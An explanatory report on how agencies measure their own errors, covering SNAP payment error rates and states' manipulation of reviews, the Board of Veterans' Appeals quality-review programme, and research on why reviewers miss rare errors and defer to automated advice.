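The threshold for counting an error is $58 a month in fiscal year 2026, up from $5 in the 1980s and 1990s, according to USDA. Only errors above the threshold count, and they count in full. This rule keeps states from being penalized for small mistakes in a complicated calculation, but it can also hide a systematic error. If a software fault cost 100,000 households $50 a month each, they would lose $60 million a year without any effect on the payment error rate.

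The threshold also complicates comparisons over time. SNAP's error rate hit a record low of 3.2% in fiscal year 2013, when the threshold was $50, double its level two years earlier. Part of the fall may reflect the higher threshold.

Reviewers are supposed to report every discrepancy, whether or not it counts as an error, so that the state can correct the benefit. The USDA Office of Inspector General found that in at least 13 of 45 cases, households kept receiving the wrong amount. One household received $278 too much every month for eight months after a review revealed its new income.

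The payment error rate measures incorrect payments rather than fraud. It includes a caseworker's typing mistake, but not a recipient's illegal sale of benefits for cash if the recipient was paid the right amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* describes separate federal and state efforts against such sales, known as trafficking. A lie about income adds to the rate if the reviewer discovers it, as does an honest mistake of the same size.

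The payment error rate's largest omission is wrongful refusals. The sample contains only households that received benefits, so underpaying an eligible family by $60 adds $60 to the state's errors, but refusing the family altogether adds nothing. Colorado's software unlawfully refused food stamps to people with drug convictions, and could have done so for years without raising the state's payment error rate.

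States draw a separate sample of refusals, suspensions and closures, which USDA uses to calculate a case and procedural error rate. This rate counts cases, not dollars, and combines wrong decisions with procedural faults, unclear notices and delays. USDA reports that it rose from 23% in fiscal year 2016 to 44.5% in 2023. In 2024 it varied widely between states, with 18% in Idaho and 82% in Georgia.

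Even a count of wrong decisions alone might be too low. Federal reviewers of these cases check whether the file justifies the state's action, and do not have to investigate the household's circumstances. If a state refuses an eligible family for not supplying a document, the file may well support the refusal, in which case the reviewers would not count it as an error.

### How states lowered their reported rates

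The department paid bonuses to the states with the lowest and most improved payment error rates until Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. By the 2015 audit, it had awarded over $220 million in bonuses since 2004 and assessed almost $27 million in penalties. Each state's own employees carried out the first review, so they were measuring the error rate that their employer's bonus depended on.

The USDA Office of Inspector General found that all eight states it visited had used private consultants or special committees to reduce the errors their reviewers had found. In one case, a reviewer discovered that a household had been overpaid because its income was higher than it had reported. The reviewer then helped the recipient look for prescription costs that nobody had mentioned when the household applied, because deducting them would offset the error. Federal policy prohibited this. Another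 reviewer reduced an error from $91 to $74 by averaging a household's income over more pay slips than usual.

Some extra checks may have made the results for individual households more accurate, but the overall error rate would still have been biased, because reviewers applied the checks only to cases they had already flagged as errors. Suppose reviewers flag 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Five of these are false alarms, but the reviewers have also missed five real errors, so the total is correct. If they re-examine only the flagged cases, they will remove the five false alarms and report 45 errors, which is too low even if every correction is sound.

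According to records the auditors found, one state sent 53 error cases to its committee, which reduced or eliminated the error in 16 of them and lowered the reported rate from 3.45% to 2.91%. Reviewers in what appears to be the same state had already used similar methods to lower the rate from 3.86% to 3.45%. Together, the two steps cut the reported rate by about a quarter without improving anyone's benefits.

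The auditors also compared seven states' rates before and after they hired a consultant. The rates fell by an average of 55%, and Wisconsin's fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. The Food and Nutrition Service objected that other factors might have contributed. The objection has some merit, since a state is most likely to seek help after an unusually bad year, and its rate would probably have fallen the next year anyway. The committee records are stronger evidence because they track the same cases before and after the intervention.

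Virginia later admitted to cruder methods. According to the Justice Department's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, a consultant had trained the state's reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they could not, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. The reviewers told their supervisors that the methods lacked integrity. Their manager responded with pressure and intimidation, which the reviewers said included threats of dismissal and bad performance reviews. The department's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* reports that Wisconsin admitted discouraging recipients from cooperating so it could drop error cases, asking leading questions, and leaving verifying information out of the files it gave to federal reviewers.

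### Why the federal check did not correct this

Federal reviewers draw their subsample from completed cases, so they never see a case the state has dropped. If a state completes less than 98% of its required sample, the regulations add 2(1 − C)S to its error rate, where C is the share completed and S is the standard error of the state's rate. In effect, the department assumes that the error rate among the missing households was two standard errors above the rate among the others.

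This adjustment is far too lenient if the state chose which cases to drop. Suppose a state samples 1,000 households that each receive $300, and overpays 100 of them by $180. Its true error rate is 6%. It then drops 50 of the overpaid households. The rate among the remaining 950 is 3.16%, with a standard error of about 0.43 percentage points. The adjustment adds 2 × 0.05 × 0.43, or 0.04 points, which makes the official rate 3.2%. This is equivalent to assuming an error rate of about 4% for the missing households, when their actual rate was 60%.

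For the completed cases, the adjustment works only if federal reviewers find the errors that states have missed or hidden. In fiscal year 2011 they disagreed with the state in 129 of 20,022 cases. When the two sets of findings are identical, x equals y and the slope is 1, so the formula returns the state's figure. The USDA Office of Inspector General re-examined 60 of these federal reviews and judged 27 inadequate. In one, the state's papers showed that a recipient's uncle gave her $350 to $500 a month, which should have counted as income, but neither the state nor the federal reviewer had included it.

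Some of the original investigations also relied on weak evidence. For 43 of the 48 items on a review, the handbook allowed a "likely conclusion", which let the reviewer assume that nothing had changed since the household last reported. One reviewer settled most of a case this way without interviewing the recipient. The Food and Nutrition Service defended the practice by arguing that stricter evidence rules would cause states to drop more cases, which could help them hide errors. Virginia's conduct supported this argument. The department has to accept some weak evidence or some missing cases, and either can bias the rate.

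The auditors wanted the department to consider having federal staff or an independent contractor do all the reviews, as a National Academy panel had recommended in 1987. The Food and Nutrition Service cited a 1989 Urban Institute study, which found no strong evidence that this would change the error rates and estimated that it would cost the federal government 16% more. But the study was done before states began hiring consultants to lower their rates. The department still reviews cases in two stages.

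According to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, the department's reviews found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, so it published no national rate for fiscal years 2015 and 2016. There are also no rates for 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the rise from 3.2% in 2013 to 10.62% in 2025 reflects worse decisions and how much reflects more honest measurement.

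The audit also led to lawsuits over the bonuses. Virginia and Wisconsin settled in April 2017 for about $7 million each, and Texas, Louisiana and Alaska also settled. Florida paid $17.5 million and gave up another $14.7 million in bonuses it had not yet received, according to the Justice Department. The consultant, Julie Osnes, and her company paid $751,571, according to the department's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability*. Mississippi, which had employed her from 2011 to 2017, later had to repay $5 million, the Northside Sun reported.

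### Billions of dollars now depend on the rate

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, enacted in July 2025, makes most states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits for the first time. From October 2027, each state's share will depend on which band its payment error rate falls in. Public Consulting Group's *PCG Summary* (2025) lists the bands.

| State's payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
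|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For the first year, states can use their error rate from either fiscal year 2025 or 2026. Based on the 2025 rates, 35 states and Guam would have to pay about $9 billion in total, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute that wants the provision repealed.

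These sums are far larger than the old penalties, which remain in force. Under the new law, a state that pays out $1 billion in benefits with a 10% error rate would have to cover $150 million of those benefits. Under the old formula, it would owe at most $4 million (10% of the benefits, multiplied by the four percentage points above 6%). It would owe nothing until the second year in a row in which there was a 95% statistical probability that its error rate was more than 5% above the national rate.

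The case for such penalties is that a state spending only federal money has too little reason to spend it carefully. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins called the 2025 rates "further proof that state accountability is severely lacking". A state that bears 15% of the cost has good reason to train caseworkers and fix its software. Nearly a quarter of states cut their error rates by at least a percentage point in 2025, but the fiscal year was three-quarters over when the law passed, so this is weak evidence of the law's effect. The law also cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, leaving states less money for the improvements it is meant to encourage.

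The samples are also too imprecise for the new bands. States review about 1,000 cases a year on average, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*. In the invented sample of 1,000 households with a true rate of 6%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.9% to 7.1%, so chance could determine whether a state pays nothing or 5%. Nebraska's 2025 rate was 5.90%. If its 2026 rate reaches 6%, it will owe about $20 million in fiscal year 2029. With an average benefit of $300, a single $300 error among 1,000 cases would raise the rate by that 0.1 percentage point.

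This gives state reviewers' managers a much stronger motive to hide errors than the old bonuses did. States now know they can be sued for hiding them, and the department has revised its handbook and retrained reviewers. But the state still conducts the first review, and a biased check can differ from a thorough one by as little as a request for two more pay slips.

States can also lower the rate, without hiding anything, by turning away households whose circumstances are hard to verify. Households with irregular wages are more likely to receive the wrong amount. Refusing them cannot add to the payment error rate, and it saves the state its share of the benefits. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that Arizona refused applicants who could not document who lived with them, even when it had no reason to doubt them, a policy it has since reversed. The number of people receiving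 SNAP in Arizona fell by more than half in the ten months after the law passed.

FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, calls the arrangement "a textbook case of bad incentives". The law also tightened eligibility, and Arizona had laid off hundreds of caseworkers, so the fall there does not measure wrongful refusals. The latest error rates for refusals are from fiscal year 2024, before any of this happened.

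Congress also created an odd incentive by giving states with a 2025 error rate of 13.33% or more an extra year before they have to pay. Alaska, at 23.15%, will owe nothing in fiscal year 2028, while New Jersey, which cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86%, may owe about $100 million.

A penalty for wrongful refusals would balance the incentives better. For each sampled refusal, the department already records separately whether the decision was wrong and whether the letter was defective, which is the start of a measure. It would need someone other than the state to investigate refused households as thoroughly as paid ones.

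## The Board of Veterans' Appeals: does quality review work?

SNAP's state reviewers showed that an agency can measure its own errors very badly. Evidence on whether quality review reduces errors is scarcer. Some of the best comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which for about 15 years chose decisions for review at random. People wrote those decisions, but software audits also depend on reviewers noticing what is wrong with a file.

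The Board hears appeals from veterans who disagree with the VA's decision on a claim. In the years the researchers studied, about 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the VA. The court can affirm the Board's decision, reverse it and grant the benefit, or send it back for the Board to redo (a "remand").

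### Every twentieth draft

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) draws on internal records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. One of the four researchers, David Ames, had run the Board's Office of Quality Review. He described a growing suspicion that "our work was not benefiting veterans" (quoted in Stanford News, *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, 2019).

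Full-time staff attorneys in his office read each selected draft for legal errors before the Board issued it. If they found one, they sent the judge a memorandum recommending a correction. The programme's stated aims were to measure accuracy and to reduce remands.

For quality review, the Board took every 20th original decision and every 10th decision in a case that the court had sent back, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (2005), testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Selecting files at fixed intervals works much like random sampling as long as nobody arranges their order.

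With random selection, hard cases and careless judges turn up equally often in the reviewed and unreviewed groups, apart from chance, so a later difference in outcomes can be attributed to the review. If supervisors had chosen the drafts, they might have picked the hardest cases, and the court would then have sent back more of the reviewed decisions even if the review had helped.

The two selection rates can mislead, however. In a hypothetical example, veterans appeal 8% of original decisions and 30% of decisions made after a remand, and review has no effect.

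| | Original decisions | Decisions after a remand | All decisions | Share appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 500 (40 appealed) | 100 (30 appealed) | 600 (70 appealed) | 11.7% |
| Not reviewed | 9,500 (760 appealed) | 900 (270 appealed) | 10,400 (1,030 appealed) | 9.9% |

The reviewed group contains more of the types of decision that tend to be appealed, which makes review appear to cause appeals. Comparing decisions only with others of the same type removes this false effect.

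Ho and colleagues compared how often veterans appealed and how often the court remanded. They report "precise estimates" that review had no appreciable effect on either. "Precise" matters here, because a small study can also find no difference simply by being too small to detect one. A rough calculation from the published totals (not the researchers' own interval) shows what this many cases can reveal. Suppose the attorneys reviewed 30,000 of 600,000 decisions, and veterans appealed about 10% of all decisions. The standard error of the difference between the two appeal rates is

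√(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/30,000 + 1/570,000)) = 0.0018

or 0.18 percentage points, for a 95% margin of about 0.35 points either way. If review had cut appeals from 10% to 9%, the data would have shown it clearly.

The programme could never have cut appeals by much more than that, though. The attorneys typically found errors in 5% to 9% of the drafts they read, and the judge received a memorandum only in those cases. Suppose they flagged 6%, and veterans would have appealed a fifth of those decisions. Even if the memoranda prevented all of those appeals, the appeal rate in the reviewed group would have fallen by only 1.2 points. If veterans would have appealed a tenth, and the memoranda prevented half of those appeals, the rate would have fallen by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. The result is therefore strong evidence against the programme as the Board ran it, but weaker evidence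 against the idea that a good memorandum can correct a bad draft.

### How the Board reached 94%

The Board reported accuracy of between 91% and 95% for over a decade. It reported 94% for 2018, when its output rose by 62%, to 85,288 decisions. The court that reviews the Board's decisions, however, reversed or remanded, at least in part, 88% of the 3,489 cases it decided on the merits in fiscal years 2003 and 2004.

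The Board's error rate of 6% is a share of all its decisions, while the court's 80% is a share of only the decisions that veterans appeal. If veterans appeal 8% of decisions and the court sends back 80% of those, it sends back 6.4% of all decisions, which is close to the Board's figure. Both figures could be right if veterans appealed nearly every flawed decision and hardly any sound ones.

The researchers could test this because they knew which decisions the Board's attorneys had reviewed. When a veteran appealed a decision that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time. When the attorneys and the court reviewed the same decisions, the attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth the court's rate, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article by two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David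 Marcus, published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR. If the court was right, the attorneys caught at most about 17% of the defective reasoning.

Measured by the court's standard, the 94% accuracy rate falls to at most about 88%. Of 1,000 reviewed decisions, the attorneys pass 940. Veterans appeal 8% of those, or about 75, and the court sends back 56. Adding the 60 errors that the attorneys caught gives 116 flawed decisions, assuming that every unappealed decision was correct. If the unappealed decisions were flawed as often as the appealed ones, accuracy would be about 24%.

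The lower figure is surely too pessimistic, since many veterans won at the Board and so had no reason to appeal. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026) reports that the Board denied only 20% of the appeals it closed in fiscal year 2025 under its current system. But the range is wide, and court records alone cannot narrow it much.

The 2021 report to ACUS by Ho and colleagues also cites as evidence that errors were about as common in all cases as in cases nobody appealed. The comparison is weak in this form because unappealed decisions are about nine-tenths of the total, so the two rates could hardly differ much.

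### Which errors counted

In *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), GAO thought the Board's standard for accuracy was too strict. A decision failed review if it had a single deficiency in any of six areas: the issues addressed, the evidence, the law cited, the reasons given, due process and format. Format, which included grammar and spelling, accounted for 38% of all deficiencies in fiscal year 2001. Excluding it would have raised that year's accuracy rate from 87% to 92%.

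GAO recommended counting only errors likely to make the court reverse or remand. The Board agreed, and by fiscal year 2004 it was reporting 93% accuracy. The change in counting could explain most of that improvement.

The new standard made sense in principle, because a misspelled word should not count as much as a misread medical opinion, and predicting what the court will do gives judges an outside standard they have reason to respect. But attorneys who predicted the court well would have passed few decisions that the court later remanded. The 2021 ACUS report warns that pressure for a high score can make reviewers more lenient even when the written standard stays the same.

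The Board also told its attorneys not to record an error where two competent people could read the evidence differently. It gave GAO the example of a veteran who dates his back injury to 1951 in one statement and 1953 in another. A judge may decide that the discrepancy damages his credibility, and a reviewer may think it trivial, but neither is plainly wrong. The rule is fair to judges, but reviewers can also use it to justify letting a doubtful decision through.

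By 2023 the Board had an explicit threshold for counting errors. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) told Congress on GAO's behalf that the attorneys looked for errors the Board called "undebatable". These were errors of customer service, errors of procedure, and errors of fact or law so serious that the outcome would have been manifestly different without them. An error counted only if a majority of the attorneys and their chief agreed on it. Requiring a majority reduces false alarms but misses more real errors. As with the checklist for automated survivor claims, the choice of which errors to count determined much of the result in advance.

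The Board's sampling, by contrast, was respectable. It wanted a monthly margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. For cases under the appeals system that began in 2019, it expected about 87.5% accuracy, which requires a sample of

1.96² × 0.875 × 0.125 / 0.05² = 168

or 164 after a small correction for a caseload of 6,000 a month. The Board reviewed about 164. Over fiscal year 2022 it found errors in 144 of 1,779 such drafts, for an accuracy of 91.9%, give or take 1.3 points. That margin takes no account of errors the attorneys overlooked.

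### What the figure was for

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design". The office responsible for catching errors also produced the score that the Board published to show how few there were. Each error the office's attorneys recorded gave a judge the chance to correct a draft, but it also lowered that score.

The Board cited that number in annual reports and at congressional hearings. Ames and colleagues argue that the Board used the programme to "mollify" Congress with an appearance of accuracy. That motive is hard to prove, and Ames was criticising an office he had once led. Whatever its motive, the Board had a clear conflict of interest because it was reporting on its own accuracy.

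People inside the VA had doubts too. According to Stanford News, the department's general counsel questioned the accuracy rates in 2010 because the court was remanding so many decisions. In 2017, about 100 staff attorneys told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in the Board, citing its higher production quota, mismanagement and poor training.

### Whether the court is a fair yardstick

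The Board's main defence is that a remand does not show its decision was wrong. It told GAO in 2023 that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. Most remands come from joint motions, in which the veteran's side and the VA's lawyers agree to send the case back. The court's clerk approves these motions without a judge examining the case.

About three-quarters of the remand reasons that Curda examined concerned the Board's explanation for its findings, which lawyers call its "reasons or bases". Veterans' lawyers and former Board staff have also criticised these remands. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, complain that such remands make up the overwhelming majority of the court's output. (Ames also helped write the study of quality review.) According to Syverud's *Foreword* (2018),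 they want the court to review the Board's findings of fact for clear error instead. Hennings, a former Board judge now at a law firm that represents veterans, says their analysis showed that the Board often reaches the same result again with better-written reasons.

The low number of reversals proves less than the Board suggests, however. The court has to leave a finding of fact alone if the record contains any plausible basis for it, so it will rarely reverse even a doubtful one. And court officials told GAO that when the VA agrees to a joint motion, it is generally acknowledging a factual or legal error or a need for more information. A remand therefore suggests fairly strongly that the Board explained its decision badly or lacked the evidence to make it, but only weakly that the veteran should have won. It would be a mistake to conclude that three-quarters of the appealed decisions had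 the wrong outcome. The one-sixth comparison is still largely valid, because both the attorneys and the court were judging the reasoning.

Most of this does not bias the randomised comparison. Veterans choose carefully which decisions to appeal, and the court may remand too readily, but both are equally true of decisions the attorneys read and decisions they did not. Neither can create a false difference between the two groups, provided the researchers count remands as a share of all decisions. Counting them as a share of appeals would reintroduce selection bias if review changed which veterans appealed.

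Quality review can improve decisions without lowering the remand rate much if the court also sends back most well explained ones. Suppose the court sends back 80% of badly explained decisions and 70% of well explained ones. A memorandum that completely repaired a bad draft would then lower the decision's chance of remand on appeal by only 10 percentage points.

Even with random selection, appeals and court remands could not show whether quality review in earlier years prevented errors that never reach the court. Veterans don't appeal mistaken grants, and they can't appeal when the Board sends a claim back to the VA's benefits staff for unnecessary work. From fiscal year 2020 to 2022, these improper remands made up 31% of all the errors that the Board's attorneys found in cases under the new system.

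The comparison also cannot detect a benefit that reached every decision equally. A cautious judge could have taken more care with every draft because any of them might be selected for review. A judge who learned from one memorandum could have avoided the same mistake in the next 50 cases, most of which nobody reviewed. Both effects would improve reviewed and unreviewed decisions alike. Randomising judges instead of drafts, so that some judges' work is reviewed and others' is not, would capture these effects, but with only about 90 judges the estimates would be much less precise.

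This limitation would be severe for software. If a reviewer finds a wrong age limit in one automated decision and a programmer corrects the code, every later decision will use the correct limit, reviewed or not. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed decisions would then show no benefit, even though the review had corrected the error throughout the system. To measure the benefit, an agency would have to compare decisions made before and after the correction, or correct the code in some offices before others.

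### Counting errors without asking why

The study ended with decisions from 2016. In a 2023 review, GAO found that the Board still could not say whether its quality review worked. Judges were free to ignore a memorandum, and the Board did not track whether they corrected the error before issuing the decision. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the result. For two of the four years GAO examined, the Board had lost the original counts of cases with errors. It also gave GAO two versions of another dataset, which showed 208 and 199 errors for fiscal year 2020, and could not explain the difference.

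GAO was also concerned that the Board counted errors without finding out what caused them. Jurisdiction errors, such as deciding an issue the Board had no power to decide, fell from about 20% of all errors in fiscal years 2020 and 2021 to 4% in 2022, and officials did not know why. Officials recorded the court's reasons for remands, except in fiscal year 2020 and half of 2022, when they were short of staff. They had not analysed the underlying causes of those remands.

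Improper remands show what a root-cause analysis would add. Officials suspected that judges were applying the old appeals system's rules to new cases because they mistakenly believed this helped the veteran. Officials had not formally studied this explanation, but it would be easy to test, since judges who had never worked under the old rules should make the mistake less often. If they made it just as often, a confusing regulation or a shared template would be a likelier cause, and retraining the judges who had worked under the old rules would be a waste of time.

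GAO recommended that the Board write a plan for answering such questions, use the answers to choose training or guidance, and then check whether the errors declined. The Board had done something similar in 2017, when it analysed remands of cases about disability ratings above the normal schedule and trained its judges accordingly.

GAO also wanted the Board to study how consistently its judges decide. It pointed to the Social Security Administration, which uses "heat maps" of errors by judge. These show whether a repeated mistake comes from one judge, whom the agency can speak to, or from many, which may mean that its policy is unclear. In 2002 GAO had suggested another method, sending the same invented claims to many adjudicators and comparing their answers. This avoids the problem that judges normally get different cases.

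The Board rejected this recommendation, arguing that forcing consistency would threaten judges' independence. GAO has the better argument. The Board can measure how judges differ without telling any of them how to decide, and it agrees that they should apply the correct legal authority consistently.

The Board has since improved its record-keeping. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page that tracks the recommendations, reports that the Board adopted written procedures in December 2024. A second official now certifies the calculation, and judges have ten days to say whether they will correct an error. The "compliance rate" has been high, though it is based on what judges say they have done or will do. The Board also gave its accuracy rate a more modest name, the "quality assurance rate".

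The recommendations on root causes and consistency were still open in March 2025. The Board had hired an outside consultant to write the plan and had begun sending judges monthly reports of their remanded decisions. The *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025* (CongressDocket, 2025), a pending bill, would require the Board's annual report to identify what contributes to remands and delays.

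In fiscal year 2024 the Board's attorneys reviewed 3,598 decisions and found 159 errors, Hennings reports, so at least 95.6% of them passed. The pass rate was higher than in 2022, which could mean that the judges made fewer mistakes or that the attorneys noticed fewer. The Board could find out more by repeating the researchers' comparison every year, following the decisions its attorneys pass and publishing how many the court sends back.

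## Why reviewers miss errors in repetitive work

The attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals may have passed flawed drafts partly because their office wanted a high score. But reviewers also overlook errors they want to find, especially in long runs of cases that are mostly correct. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, mostly in people checking dials, baggage images and mammograms. Some of their findings apply to people who read case files, and some of their methods can help an auditor estimate how many errors a review misses.

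### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study lapses of attention among men who watched radar screens for hours. He had military volunteers watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a clock-like dial in single steps, and report every occasional double step. Mackworth reported in 1948 that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, and more gradually after that. Shorter spells, breaks and feedback all improved accuracy, and amphetamines improved it briefly.

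The decline can come sooner among airport screeners. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes under a high workload.

A large trial in English breast screening, however, found no such loss. Two specialists there read every mammogram, usually in the same order, so if both tire, they will be least alert for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned the second reader to go through each batch either in the same order as the first or in reverse. Reversing the order should have left at least one reader fresh for each woman, but it made no difference. Across nearly 38,000 batches, covering 1.19 million women, readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reverse order and 0.87% with the same order.

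Individual readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. Over those 40 cases, the share of women they wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Since they still found about as many cancers, they must have been raising fewer false alarms.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so a full day of reading might have produced a different result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also suggest that readers who start by recalling women on the slightest sign can later require stronger signs without missing much. Reviewers who record only "undebatable" errors, as the Board's attorneys did, have less room to become stricter without missing errors. An agency can check its records for this drift. If it assigns files in random order, reviewers should flag about the same share at the end of a session as at the start.

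### Errors that seldom occur

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search for targets in displays somewhat like those at an airport checkpoint. When half of the displays contained a target, the searchers missed 7% of them. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. The targets stayed in view until the searcher answered, unlike Mackworth's double steps. Wolfe proposed that people stop searching sooner when they keep answering "nothing there" and keep being right.

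*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) tested another explanation, that people often see the target but have already pressed the wrong key. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. Half could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | Tools missed, with correction key |
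|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The first group's results closely matched Wolfe's. People in the second group could correct themselves. They initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, but after their corrections, rarity had no statistically significant effect. With ten people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the caseload of a Boston breast-screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. They took their normal time, so hasty key presses cannot explain the misses. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, in which half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found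 seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a test and that no patient depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory. That seems right, although people who know they are being tested may search harder. False alarms were somewhat less common in the clinic (20%, against 27% in the laboratory), as one would expect if radiologists demand more evidence when cancer is rare, but the difference was not statistically significant.

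Rarity does not increase misses in every experiment. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study in which rarity did not significantly change radiologists' accuracy, although a later reanalysis found that it changed their confidence. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

People can also miss a particular kind of target because it is rare, even when other kinds are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably catches wrong income figures may still overlook a fault that occurs once in a thousand files, and an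 average detection rate would not show this.

The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done worked, but this also increased false alarms. More recent work has looked at motivation and attention. One paper's title states its finding: *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, which would explain why slowing people down does not help.

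### From pictures to case files

The evidence on declining attention is the least applicable to file review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic experiments used signals that disappeared, so a brief lapse in attention was enough to miss one. A file remains available, so a reviewer can reread a page after a lapse.

A hasty key press is also unlikely to matter much in slower work. Fleck and Mitroff's searchers answered in under three seconds, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and a lawyer spends minutes on a file. Any of them could still stop searching too early or become reluctant to call something an error. Files also present difficulties that pictures do not, because the error may be a missing document, or a date on page 3 that contradicts one on page 50, and a reviewer who does not know the rule can look straight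 at the mistake without recognising it.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) provides a rare measurement of what legal reviewers miss. It examined debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person sued did not respond and the creditor asked the court for a default judgment. Court attorneys there spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. The study re-examined 92 randomly sampled requests, all of which the court had granted, and found that six had defects that should have blocked judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.

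Six cases are a very small sample. If the court normally caught 39% of such defects, it would still miss six in a row about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). But its detection rate is unlikely to be much higher than 39%.

The researchers also gave similar files to law students. Working without AI, the students rejected eight of the 11 cases with a blocking defect (73%). These defects were about as rare for the students (11 of 204 readings) as for the court (six of 92), so rarity cannot explain the gap. The students had up to ten minutes per case, recent training and a website that made them answer a separate question about each requirement, and they knew their answers were being studied. They were also more suspicious in general, and found a blocking defect in 18% of the cases that had none. The study cannot show which of these differences explain the gap, but a court could easily test the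 checklist and the extra time itself.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates the effect of effort more cleanly by testing an AI reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written financial briefs containing planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may behave differently, but they also can't find a discrepancy between two documents if they have time to open only one.

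### Deference to automated advice

Someone who reviews an automated decision usually sees the software's answer before forming their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that answer even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Experiments have produced mixed results on the strength of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Most of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly, or gave experts a task unlike their own work. All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks, and three other studies of this kind found only weak evidence of it. Officials who review files for a living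 may therefore be less prone to automation bias than the best-known experiments suggest, unless a production quota gives them the same incentive to hurry.

*What is Human in Judgment (2026)* compared members of the US public with cadets at the West Point military academy. Participants gave their own answer, then saw advice from an AI system and could change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and the cadets in 3.9%.

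Experiments with officials have also found no automation bias. Researchers showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. With either source, they followed the prediction more readily when it was unfavourable to a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and they found no ethnic pattern. They ran this study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suspect the scandal had made officials more careful, in which case the result may not last.

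These experiments mostly test whether people accept a visibly wrong recommendation. A reviewer can also fail to look for a problem because the software flagged nothing. That failure is more likely in an audit, and the West Point comparison did not measure it.

In the Los Angeles study, half of the students worked with an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. This table shows how many defective cases each group rejected, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

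| What the defect should have done | Defective cases | Rejected by students alone | Rejected by students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
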